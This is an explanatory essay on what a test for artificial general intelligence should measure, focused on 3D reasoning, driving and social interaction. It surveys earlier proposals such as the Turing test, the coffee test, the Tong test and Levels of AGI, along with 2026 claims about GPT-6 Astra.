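# Defining a test for artificial general intelligence: 3D reasoning, self-driving and social interaction

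## What a test for AGI is meant to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Authors disagree about which tasks count and which people the machine has to match. A test for AGI is meant to replace that argument with a procedure. Testers give the system certain tasks, compare its results with people's, and apply a rule known beforehand. One such test would require human-level competence at reasoning about three-dimensional space, driving a car and dealing with other people. Its parts come from separate proposals, and the combination has no single author.

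The lack of an accepted test for AGI became hard to ignore in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this remark as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

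Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test for AGI. Brockman pointed to Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar problems, but the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Huang had at least two definitions available, but the September post mentioned neither. In March, he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, as Roytburg recalls in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) gives another Nvidia definition, top-tier scores on professional exams across many fields.

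OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the company has built a benchmark of such work, called GDPval. The launch materials for GPT-6 Astra left GDPval out, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026).

Brockman and Huang offered nothing against which anyone could check the claim, although the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, has compared Astra with tests that others had proposed. This lack of a test is a more serious problem than any sales motive. Nvidia sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, but that financial interest does not make the claim false.

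### Where the term came from, and how it moved

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, appears to have been the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant machines that were at least as complex and fast as the human brain, could acquire general knowledge and reason from it, and were "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The paper's examples include organising a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The machines had to be able to take a person's place in such tasks, but they did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

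Gubrud also expected real systems to be only roughly human-like, and to develop in unexpected forms that bypass human equivalence. This is a problem for anyone trying to identify the moment when machines match humans, because there may be no such moment. Machines may instead be far ahead at some things and behind at others for a long time.

The name caught on independently of Gubrud's paper. In the early 2000s the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was collecting chapters for a book on building general intelligence, with the working title "Real AI". He knew the title was too edgy, since narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, is real AI too. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel felt it lacked pizazz but had nothing better, as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, in *Ben Goertzel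 on AGI as a Field* (2013). He learned of Gubrud's paper only later. The published book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), used the name for research that aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term. As the name of a research field, it did not need to specify what would count as achieving general intelligence.

The term AGI acquired several definitions, and some became narrower. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (Scientific American) that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If Mitchell is right, people narrowed the definition to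 what machines were likely to manage, which excluded Gubrud's examples of the mine and the airplane.

The bar for AGI has also risen. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser writes that many people now conflate generality with superhuman ability, although the two are separate: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes from this that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, and said so in print in 2023. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, says today's machines still do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark. More data about Astra would do little to bring the three into agreement, because each could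 accept every measurement the others cited and still apply a different criterion: breadth for Agüera y Arcas, efficiency of learning for Bach and originality for Goertzel.

### Definition, benchmark, threshold, forecast

Much of the argument over Astra fails to distinguish four questions: what AGI means, which tasks to set, what counts as passing, and when a machine will pass. OpenAI's charter is a convenient example for separating them.

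The charter's phrase about economically valuable work roughly defines AGI, but nobody can administer it to a machine as a test. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that even choosing economic value as the measure is a value judgement, since what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Johnson also questions OpenAI's other wording, AI that is "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions and with what tools. Somebody has to answer these questions before testing can begin.

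A benchmark, such as GDPval, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Deciding whether a system has passed also requires a threshold, the score or condition that counts as passing. The charter is of little help in setting one. "Most" work might mean more than half of all tasks, or half of all occupations, or the occupations that account for half of all wages. "Outperform humans" might mean beating the average worker or the best one. Two people can agree on the definition and the benchmark and still reach opposite conclusions about whether a system passed, because they chose different thresholds.

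A forecast of how likely AGI is by a given date is vague if its definition or threshold is vague. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 and someone who expects it after 2040 may agree exactly on what machines will be able to do in each of those years. It also matters whether the forecast is about the economy or the machine. Basil Halperin, an economist whom Roytburg interviewed, would look for AGI in real interest rates (interest rates after inflation), which as a rule of thumb should rise by about a point for each extra percentage point of economic growth. Astra's release barely moved them. That is decent evidence about what investors expect from the economy, but weaker evidence about what the system can do. A system could match people at every task on a list and still take years to raise growth because of regulation, cost or habit.

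### Whether the test measures what it is named after

Even after someone has settled on a definition, a benchmark, a threshold and a date, a test for AGI can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after.

Chess is the standard cautionary example. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and two colleagues, also pioneers of the field, called chess the intellectual game par excellence and thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring ultra-intelligent machines very close. MIRI's *What is AGI?* contrasts both statements with what happened in the 1990s, when programs that did nothing but play chess overtook the best human players and AGI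 did not arrive.

Treating chess as a test of general intelligence was an understandable mistake. People become strong players through memory, planning, patience and an ability to learn from books and defeats. These are useful elsewhere, so a person's skill at chess is some evidence of wider ability. A program's skill is not, because it could play just as well by searching enormous numbers of positions. Newell and colleagues partly anticipated this when they allowed that there might be a trick that would be to human thought what the wheel is to the leg. Chess was therefore a poor test for machines from the start, and critics of AI had reason to reject it even after a machine passed. They are often accused of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it, sometimes rightly.

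The same worry applies to any modern benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in testing AI and gives two ways it can fail. The tasks may not isolate the ability in question, or the test may be contaminated, meaning that the questions or close copies of them were in the system's training data. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says in *Information Age* that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. His doubt is a reason to combine several tests into one composite, but combining three poor measures would not produce a good one.

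### What people want the verdict for

How much of this matters depends on what somebody means to do with the result.

A test meant only to describe a system needs wide coverage, fine detail and realistic error margins, but it doesn't need a threshold. Burnell and colleagues propose a test of this kind, which profiles a system's strengths and weaknesses across ten mental faculties and compares each with the performance of a sample of people. Testers can replace the tasks when they leak or become too easy. Reducing the profile to a pass or a fail would discard most of the information the researcher wanted.

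Settling a forecast calls for nearly the reverse. Forecasters who have staked money or reputation on a date need resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle the question, and these must not change even if the tasks come to look silly. Outsiders must be able to see the result, and someone must have the authority to rule on it. Construct validity matters less than one might think. "Will a computer beat the world chess champion in a match by 2000?" would have been an excellent forecasting question in 1976. It would have resolved cleanly in 1997, though nobody would have learned anything about AGI from the answer. The danger is that people will later treat the answer to a narrow question like this as an answer to the broader question about AGI.

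The requirements for a test are strictest when its result triggers a decision. The threshold has to reflect the different consequences of a false alarm and a missed alarm, and the result must arrive while there is still time to act. The test also has to resist manipulation by people with a stake in the outcome. For example, AGI was once a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a link that Brockman told reporters no longer existed. Decisions also depend on more than ability. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it will tend to do, and they insist that tests of mental abilities cannot replace trials of the system in its intended setting.

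OpenAI's safety framework has a "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Fried reports that once OpenAI judged that Astra might reach that level, it slowed the release to add safety testing, then restricted the strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. The threshold covered only one danger but affected how OpenAI released the model, while OpenAI attached no comparable consequence to the word AGI.

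### Why 3D reasoning, driving and social interaction

Most adults can work out how a room would look from the opposite corner, merge into moving traffic, and notice that a friend is annoyed. Few could write down how they do it, which is a large part of why these tasks appeal to test designers. Written exams work well for testing what people can put into words about law or medicine, but licensing authorities do not usually let new drivers onto the road after a theory test alone. Written exams also allow plenty of time. Burnell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has to identify hazards quickly, because a correct answer can be useless if it comes late.

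A test made up only of tasks that people find difficult, such as advanced mathematics, may miss failures at tasks a child can do. Walsh confidently predicted that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Burnell and colleagues recommend including tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, alongside tasks at the limit of human ability. They also list social cognition among the areas where good tests are scarce.

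Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the idea that tasks that are easy for people might be hard for machines, and vice versa. In 1988, Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very difficult to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving about. He attributed this to evolution. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has refined sight and movement so well that people use them without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and evolution has had little time to improve it. It feels hard because humans are not very good at it, and an engineer trying to build it has less to reproduce.

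The explanation is plausible, but it fits 3D reasoning better than driving or social understanding. Humans did not evolve to drive, so it applies to driving only through the older skills of seeing, steering a body and guessing what others are about to do. Social understanding is old too, but people have also written a great deal about one another's feelings and motives, and a language model can learn from that text. Scarcity of data may explain much of what Moravec saw, since there is plenty of writing to learn from but no comparable record of what it is like to move a hand. If so, the gap should close wherever somebody collects the recordings, and an ability that looked like a mark of general intelligence could turn out to have been hard for AI because training examples were scarce.

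A task can be hard for machines without requiring general intelligence, as chess showed. MIRI's *What is AGI?* acknowledges that an AI scientist in the 1960s might well have taken a capable self-driving car as proof of AGI, without foreseeing that Google would map the roads in fine detail beforehand.

Including driving in the test also means taking a side in the argument over how to define AGI. It returns to something like Gubrud's conception, in which a machine must be able to replace a pilot as well as a planner. Someone who defines AGI as the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer could accept every result of a road test and still deny that the results are relevant to whether a machine is AGI.

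## Choosing among the tests already proposed

Researchers have been proposing tests of general machine intelligence since 1950, so a test that combines 3D reasoning, driving and social interaction can borrow from earlier work. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described a similar range of abilities in 1970. According to Scientific American, he predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Most formal proposals cover much less, and several lack a clear rule for passing.

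### Conversation, study and work

The oldest proposal is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, now better known as the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes, and people have often treated that forecast as a pass mark. Later organisers chose their own conditions. From 1990 Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that passed. MIRI expected that a winner would have to fool half the judges during 30 minutes of free conversation that included sound and images. Forecasters on the website Metaculus use a stricter version in which experts ask questions for two hours.

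The imitation game tests part of social interaction, but not 3D reasoning or self-driving. A judge can ask how to merge into traffic, but will learn only how well the machine talks about merging. A bigger weakness is that the machine succeeds by deceiving the judge. The AI researcher Andrew Ng points out that programs in Loebner's contest needed to imitate human typing errors, perhaps more than they needed to show intelligence (Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*). Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Position*, similarly argue that the game often reveals how easy people are to fool, and that it cannot be a sufficient test because language models already pass some versions. Longer sessions with expert judges would fix some of this, but a machine would still have to hide whatever it does better than people, such as multiplying ten-digit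 numbers instantly, and there is no reason for a test of human-level competence to penalize that.

Nils Nilsson, another of AI's founding researchers, wanted to replace the imitation game with an employment test. At first he required programs to be able to do the jobs humans ordinarily do. He then required only that machines have the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, whether or not any employer uses them, partly because many of today's jobs will probably vanish anyway, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI leaned towards this test and suggested listing important jobs and giving the machine a vocational exam for each, such as the written and road exams for an American commercial driver's licence.

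The employment test could cover all three abilities if whoever wrote its list of jobs included truck drivers, carpenters and nurses. However, no human being could pass it. MIRI concedes this, but replies that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should learn much faster. That is a fair point about what a machine could learn, but it changes the standard of comparison from a person to something like the whole workforce. A machine that could do any one of fifty ordinary jobs after the usual training would match people in the sense meant by most definitions, and it might still fail a long list of professional exams.

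Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine may do well on a test designed for humans without being able to do what a human with a similar score could do. For example, someone marking a nursing exam can assume that a human candidate recognises a frightened patient, but has to check whether a machine does.

The same problem affects Ben Goertzel's robot college student test. Goertzel would accept that AGI exists once a robot can enrol in a human university, take classes in the same way as humans and get its degree. The test's main attraction is that universities set their courses for other purposes and have no stake in the result. But what it measures depends almost entirely on how "in the same way as humans" is interpreted. A robot that attends in person has to find the lecture hall, handle laboratory equipment and get on with the other members of a group project, while a program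 that takes the degree online may need to do little beyond written work. No ordinary degree requires driving, so neither version tests it. Many intelligent adults also never take a degree, and a robot that studied at the normal pace would graduate years after its developers had replaced it with a better system.

Ng's Turing-AGI test keeps the judge from Turing's test but doesn't require the machine to deceive the judge. The machine gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software, but no webcam, and the judge designs several days of work for it. In Ng's example, the machine trains as a call-centre operator, then takes calls with ongoing feedback. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional, who can take the same test with the same equipment.

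Ng's best argument for this arrangement is that it keeps the test secret. When developers know a benchmark's questions, they end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. A judge who can invent any job and reveals nothing beforehand prevents this. Any fixed set of questions also covers only a small part of intelligence, and Ng's test has the same problem unless it includes many jobs, because doing well in a call centre mainly shows that a machine can do that job. Ng gives no number of jobs or judges, and no way to compare two machines that faced different judges. Still, the Turing-AGI test would measure social interaction better than Turing's game does, since an angry customer has a problem and wants it solved. The test cannot measure driving or any 3D reasoning that a judge cannot put on a screen.

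### Making coffee and driving a truck

In 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that robots would never be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Goertzel and colleagues turned the prediction into a test in 2012. The robot must enter an average American house, find the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cabinet.

Of the short proposals, the coffee test covers 3D reasoning best. The robot has to search a space it has never seen, remember where it has looked, and judge whether a jug will fit under a spout. The test involves no social interaction, because nobody else need be at home. Its rules also need a good deal of work. They don't specify a number of houses, a time limit or a success rate, and they don't exclude a robot with a built-in coffee maker, which would defeat the purpose of the test. Even with better rules, a company could train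 a robot in thousands of kitchens until it could make coffee but do nothing else. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a harder variant in 2022, in which the machine must work as a competent cook in any kitchen. Cooking involves far more kinds of object and ways to go wrong, so a specialised solution would be harder to build.

The equivalent test for driving is "Truck AGI", which a machine passes if it can drive a truck from the East Coast of the United States to the West Coast. Almost anyone could tell whether the truck had arrived, so the test is easier to judge than most definitions of AGI. The journey also requires some 3D reasoning to estimate gaps and a little social judgement to guess what other motorists will do.

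Like chess, however, the truck journey is a weak test of general intelligence, because engineers can build a system for it alone. Morris and colleagues conclude that a car with Level 5 automation, meaning one that can drive anywhere a typical person could, would probably be a *narrow* AI performing at one of their two highest levels. On that view, a machine could drive better than 99 per cent of motorists and be no closer to general intelligence. So a truck driver's skill can be informative only as one part of a wider test, and only if the same system takes the other parts.

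### Lists of abilities

The proposal closest to the three-part test comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He set four targets for machines: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. A machine that met all four would recognise a type of chair it had never seen before, follow a conversation, tie shoelaces, and keep track of what another person does and doesn't know.

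Children's ages are a convenient yardstick because everybody has some idea of what a child can do. Using them also helps keep a test from consisting only of difficult academic work. But Brooks's ages are targets for research, and a tester would have to add tasks, samples of children and a pass mark. Abilities probably cannot be ranked by age this neatly, either. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that different cognitive abilities can be in tension, and that young children are flexible, fast learners partly at the expense of long-term planning. A machine that recognises objects as well as a two-year-old may therefore have nothing like a two-year-old's capacity to learn. Driving does not fit Brooks's scheme, because children are not allowed to drive on the road.

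Marcus has preferred lists of adult accomplishments. Besides the kitchen task, the 2022 list required a machine to understand a film, understand a novel, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues approve of attaching tasks to a definition, but they object that passing these might not show that a system is AGI, although failing some of them might show that it is not.

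Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, later agreed on ten tasks as the basis of a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. They set an unusually clear pass mark. Success on at least eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The list kept the film and novel tasks, dropped the kitchen task, and added producing books, screenplays and scientific discoveries good enough to win major prizes.

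Those additions make the list a poor guide to human-level ability, because hardly anyone writes a Pulitzer-quality book, and a machine could match most people at everything they do without writing one. The eight-out-of-ten rule is also flawed because it treats the tasks as interchangeable. A system could pass while failing both the film and the novel, the tasks that have the most to do with understanding people. A similar allowance would be riskier in a test of three abilities, because it might let a system pass without one of them.

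The most elaborate proposal is the Tong test, named after the Chinese word for "general". *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing a machine in a simulated three-dimensional world, where it handles objects and interacts with people who join through virtual reality. The paper argues that if 100 tasks are too few to establish that a system is general, then so are 101, and so on for any number. It concludes that a test of AGI must be able to generate infinitely many tasks.

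To do this they define a task as a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target). Each φ is a set of situations that count as equivalent for the task. A situation s belongs to the set if f₁(s) = t₁, f₂(s) = t₂, ..., f_k(s) = t_k, where each f is a feature of the situation and each t is the value it must have. For example, the cup is empty in the initial set and full in the target set, and nothing else about the kitchen matters. Features can be physical, such as an object's position, or social, such as what somebody believes about that position. A task could therefore be to put the keys on the shelf and make sure that the visitor knows they are there. The software can produce endless new scenes by sampling different combinations of objects, actions and beliefs.

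Peng and colleagues would grade machines on vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning, with five levels for each, and on a sixth scale for values. To measure values, testers give the machine no instructions. They put a cup dangerously near the edge of a table and see whether the machine moves it. They also ask what a household machine would do about a crying baby that nobody had told it to look after, or a small child who wanted sharp scissors. Tidying a table might require vision at level two, motor skill at level three, reasoning at level three and values at level two. The machine's level on each scale is the level of the hardest task it can complete, so the result is six numbers.

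Peng and colleagues' test is the best available model for testing 3D reasoning and social interaction together, and it rightly treats a person's beliefs as part of the state of the world. The argument about infinite tasks is much weaker. Peng and colleagues accept that nobody can run infinitely many tasks, so every machine tested will face a finite sample, which by their own reasoning is too small. The variety of the sample is what matters. Their software generates layouts of indoor rooms, which cannot show whether a machine can drive on a motorway, however many rooms it generates.

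The scoring has two further problems. Grading a machine by the hardest task it has completed reveals little about how often it fails, and failure rates matter a great deal when a task involves a baby. Also, if a machine lacks one of the abilities, the platform supplies it from a library of ready-made algorithms. A language model that could not see would be given a vision algorithm, and the score would measure the combination. Peng and colleagues do not set an overall pass mark. They have built several of the components, but *The Tong Test* contains no results for a machine that has been through the whole procedure.

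### Why Levels of AGI leaves out physical tasks

Morris and colleagues' own proposal, Levels of AGI, is a way of classifying systems, and they deliberately don't offer a benchmark. They rate a system's performance and generality separately. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

Performance has five levels above level zero, which means no AI. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The percentiles include only people who have the skill in question, so testers would compare a machine's written English with that of fluent, literate adults and, on the same principle,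 its driving with that of people who can drive. Each system is also rated as either narrow or general. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, was Exceptional and narrow. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging and general, because it was competent at a few things, such as short essays, and weaker at most others.

Separating generality from performance clears up part of the disagreement described earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. Morris and colleagues agree that language models are general, but argue that generality without reliable performance is not enough, and they place his definition at the Emerging level. They think Competent AGI best matches what most people have meant by AGI. This level requires a system to be at least as good as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

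However, the proposals define "competent" differently. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and advisory company Forrester, uses the word for the first of four stages of AGI, in which a system works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. That is a far lower bar than the one Morris and colleagues set, which is to match the median skilled adult on most tasks. They would call a system confined to one domain narrow. Two people who announce "competent AGI" could therefore mean very different things.

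Morris and colleagues do not require a system to perform physical tasks to count as AGI, though they think the ability to do so makes it more general. They observe that most definitions concern cognitive tasks and that machines' physical abilities seem to lag behind their other abilities. They allow that a machine might need experience of the physical world to learn some cognitive tasks, in which case a body could be necessary on some routes to AGI even though the definition doesn't require one.

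A test of whether machines match people ought to include things that people do easily and machines do badly, so the fact that robots lag is not a good reason to leave out physical tasks. A better argument is that people who are paralysed keep their general intelligence, so it cannot consist in moving one's limbs. But someone who cannot move can still imagine a room from the opposite corner, judge whether a van will fit through a gap, and notice that the driver is angry. Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to include spatial reasoning and social intelligence, especially theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. Their definition therefore covers two of the three abilities. It also partly covers driving, since much of the skill lies in seeing and deciding, and a computer can turn a steering wheel without a robot's hand.

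Levels of AGI leaves open the most practical questions, which are what tasks to include and how many a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the required percentage to be very high, but probably below 100. They also write that identifying tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is *not* AGI at a given level. These two statements are in tension. If a system can fail a few tasks and still be general, failing one task does not rule it out unless that task is essential. A test that makes driving compulsory therefore assumes that driving is essential, and Levels of AGI provides no support for that assumption.

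They also want testers to keep adding tasks, because nobody can list in advance everything a general intelligence could do. This would make a benchmark harder to prepare for, and a system could pass in March and fail in June without having changed.

Some proposals specify the parts more fully than *Levels of AGI* does. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), for instance, derives a score from the categories that psychologists use to measure human intelligence.

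### What testers have tried on GPT-6 Astra

One week after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society compared the model's known results with tests that researchers had proposed. The tests included Turing's game, the coffee test, the robot student, Nilsson's employment test, Levels of AGI and the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage, along with benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars.

Astra's results were strong, and nearly all of them came from work at a computer. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which consists of tasks in ordinary software. On AutomationBench, another test of agents, it scored 41.4 per cent. Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3. The society treats these results as evidence about several dimensions of general intelligence and adds that nobody had directly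 evaluated Astra on others. None of the scores it sets out came from driving, kitchen work or a conversation in which Astra had to work out what somebody felt.

For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The same was true of the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. This evidence is weaker than it looks. A newer model is probably at least as good at conversation as its predecessors, but confirming this requires testing the newer model itself.

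The society makes a related point about the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to which OpenAI published a solution days after Astra's release. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it. Astra's work is close to a task on Marcus's 2022 list, converting proofs into symbolic form. Crediting Astra with the discovery as well would mean adding together the abilities of separate models, and by that standard a chess program, a self-driving car and a chatbot would together count as a general intelligence.

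*On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, reproduces part of Marcus's first reaction to Astra. He found the ARC-AGI result impressive but no proof of AGI. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and called his own view very tentative. He was right to be tentative, because a machine might pass a test that nobody has tried on it. Some of the older tests would be awkward to try. The coffee test would require a robot and software to connect it to Astra, and if a cup spilled, the gripper might be the cause.

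### Which parts to keep

No single proposal will serve as the three-part test, but several contain parts worth using. The Tong test offers scenes in which a machine has to reason about objects and people together. A tester could follow Ng in keeping tasks secret until the day of the test and using real people with real problems. Levels of AGI states a machine's performance as a percentile of people who have the skill, which a tester could also do. The driving part has to come from other proposals. The employment test is the only broad proposal with an obvious place for driving, and MIRI's suggestion of a licensing exam is a starting point, although the exam's half-hour road test was not designed for machines.

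The table shows how far each proposal covers the three abilities.

| Proposal | 3D reasoning | Driving | Social interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | In words only | No | Conversation |
| Employment test | If the listed jobs need it | If a driving job is on the list | If the listed jobs need it |
| Robot college student | Some, if it attends in person | No | Some, if it attends in person |
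| Turing-AGI test | On a screen only | No | Remote work with people |
| Coffee test | Yes | No | No |
| Truck AGI | As far as driving needs it | Yes | Other road users only |
| Brooks's child ages | Recognising and handling objects | No | Yes, to the level of an eight-year-old |
| Marcus–Brundage ten tasks | Very little | No | Characters in films and novels |
| Tong test | Yes, in simulation | No | Yes, in simulation |
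| Levels of AGI | Recommended, no tasks set | Not required | Recommended, no tasks set |

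## Setting the human standard and the test conditions

A tester who adopts the percentile scale from Levels of AGI still has to decide whose scores go into the percentiles and under what conditions people and machines take the test. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks. The same machine can score well above one group's baseline and well below another's, and changing the test conditions can raise its score by tens of points.

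### Which people to compare with

The most natural reading of "human-level" is the level of the average adult, which sets an odd standard for driving. Suppose that 30 per cent of adults cannot drive and score nothing, while the others average 74 out of 100. The overall average is about 52, a poor score for anyone who drives. Levels of AGI avoids this problem by using the median skilled adult as its standard. A driving licence is a convenient sign of who has the skill, though testers could also use crash rates or legal standards. Social interaction requires no licence, and nearly every adult can tell to some extent when a friend is annoyed. The tester must therefore either count everyone as skilled or pick a profession, such as nursing, which makes the test harder.

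A well-educated adult is a more demanding comparison for tasks that resemble schoolwork, but probably not for driving. Experts are the right comparison if the machine is going to replace experts. No individual could meet a standard set by the best person at each task, because the best driver and the best judge of other people's feelings are almost certainly different people.

The table applies these standards to one imaginary system that scores 70 on 3D reasoning, 68 on driving and 69 on social interaction. All the numbers are invented.

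| Comparison group | 3D reasoning | Driving | Social interaction | Result for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult, including non-drivers | 58 | 52 | 62 | Passes |
| Well-educated adult, including non-drivers | 66 | 60 | 67 | Passes |
| Median skilled adult | 60 | 74 | 63 | Fails driving |
| Expert (90th percentile of skilled adults) | 83 | 89 | 82 | Fails everything |
| Best person at each task | 98 | 97 | 96 | Fails everything |

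The system matches the well-educated adult but falls short of the median skilled adult, although "well-educated" sounds like the higher standard. Whether it has reached human level therefore depends on which group it is compared with, and announcements tend to omit this.

Published results diverge in a similar way. On ARC-AGI-3, whose baseline comes from ordinary members of the public, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. The two tests differ in their tasks as well as in the people they compare models with, so the results are not directly comparable, but an employer would learn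 more from Epoch's standard.

For the three-part test, the median skilled adult is the best default, mainly because a driving standard that includes non-drivers makes no sense. This standard is stricter than it sounds, because a machine that beats the median at all three abilities is more of an all-rounder than most people. If the abilities were unrelated, only one adult in eight would be above the median on all of them (½ × ½ × ½). They are probably related, so the share is likely to be higher, but it could reach half only if the same people were in the top half for every ability.

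### DeepMind's framework, step by step

Burnell and colleagues' proposal has the fullest account of how to choose the tasks and the people together. It begins with a taxonomy of ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several basic faculties. The taxonomy covers what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine need not work like a brain to score well.

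The three abilities fit this scheme unevenly. Social interaction corresponds roughly to a single faculty. 3D reasoning is spread across faculties, with depth and location under perception and the layout of remembered scenes under memory. Driving needs perception, attention and motor control. It also needs speed, which Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure but do not include among the ten faculties.

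Each task should isolate one ability, and each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines. An independent third party audits both the tasks and the results.

A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The proposed sample is demographically representative of adults who have finished upper secondary school, because real situations call for knowledge that people usually develop in adulthood and sharpen through formal education. This requirement is sensible for reasoning about a contract but less convincing for social understanding, since someone who left school at 14 may be just as good at noticing embarrassment. It would also wrongly exclude many excellent drivers.

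In the last step, the tester turns the scores into a profile by calculating the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost everyone in the sample.

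Burnell and colleagues considered a still higher bar, the best score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. This is a good reason not to use the best person at each task as the standard. Larger samples tend to have higher top scores, so recruiting more people would tend to raise the bar.

The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and researchers have yet to show how a weakness in one faculty affects performance in real work. The three-part test can still use the same rules for sampling and equal conditions, and add a pass mark, which the profiles lack.

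### Whether "human-level" refers to anything

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" is not a proper definition, whichever people are sampled. People differ by culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources. People are also not general in any formal sense. They fail at arithmetic that is trivial for a machine, and they succeed at conversation because they grew up among other speakers. Majumdar concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison.

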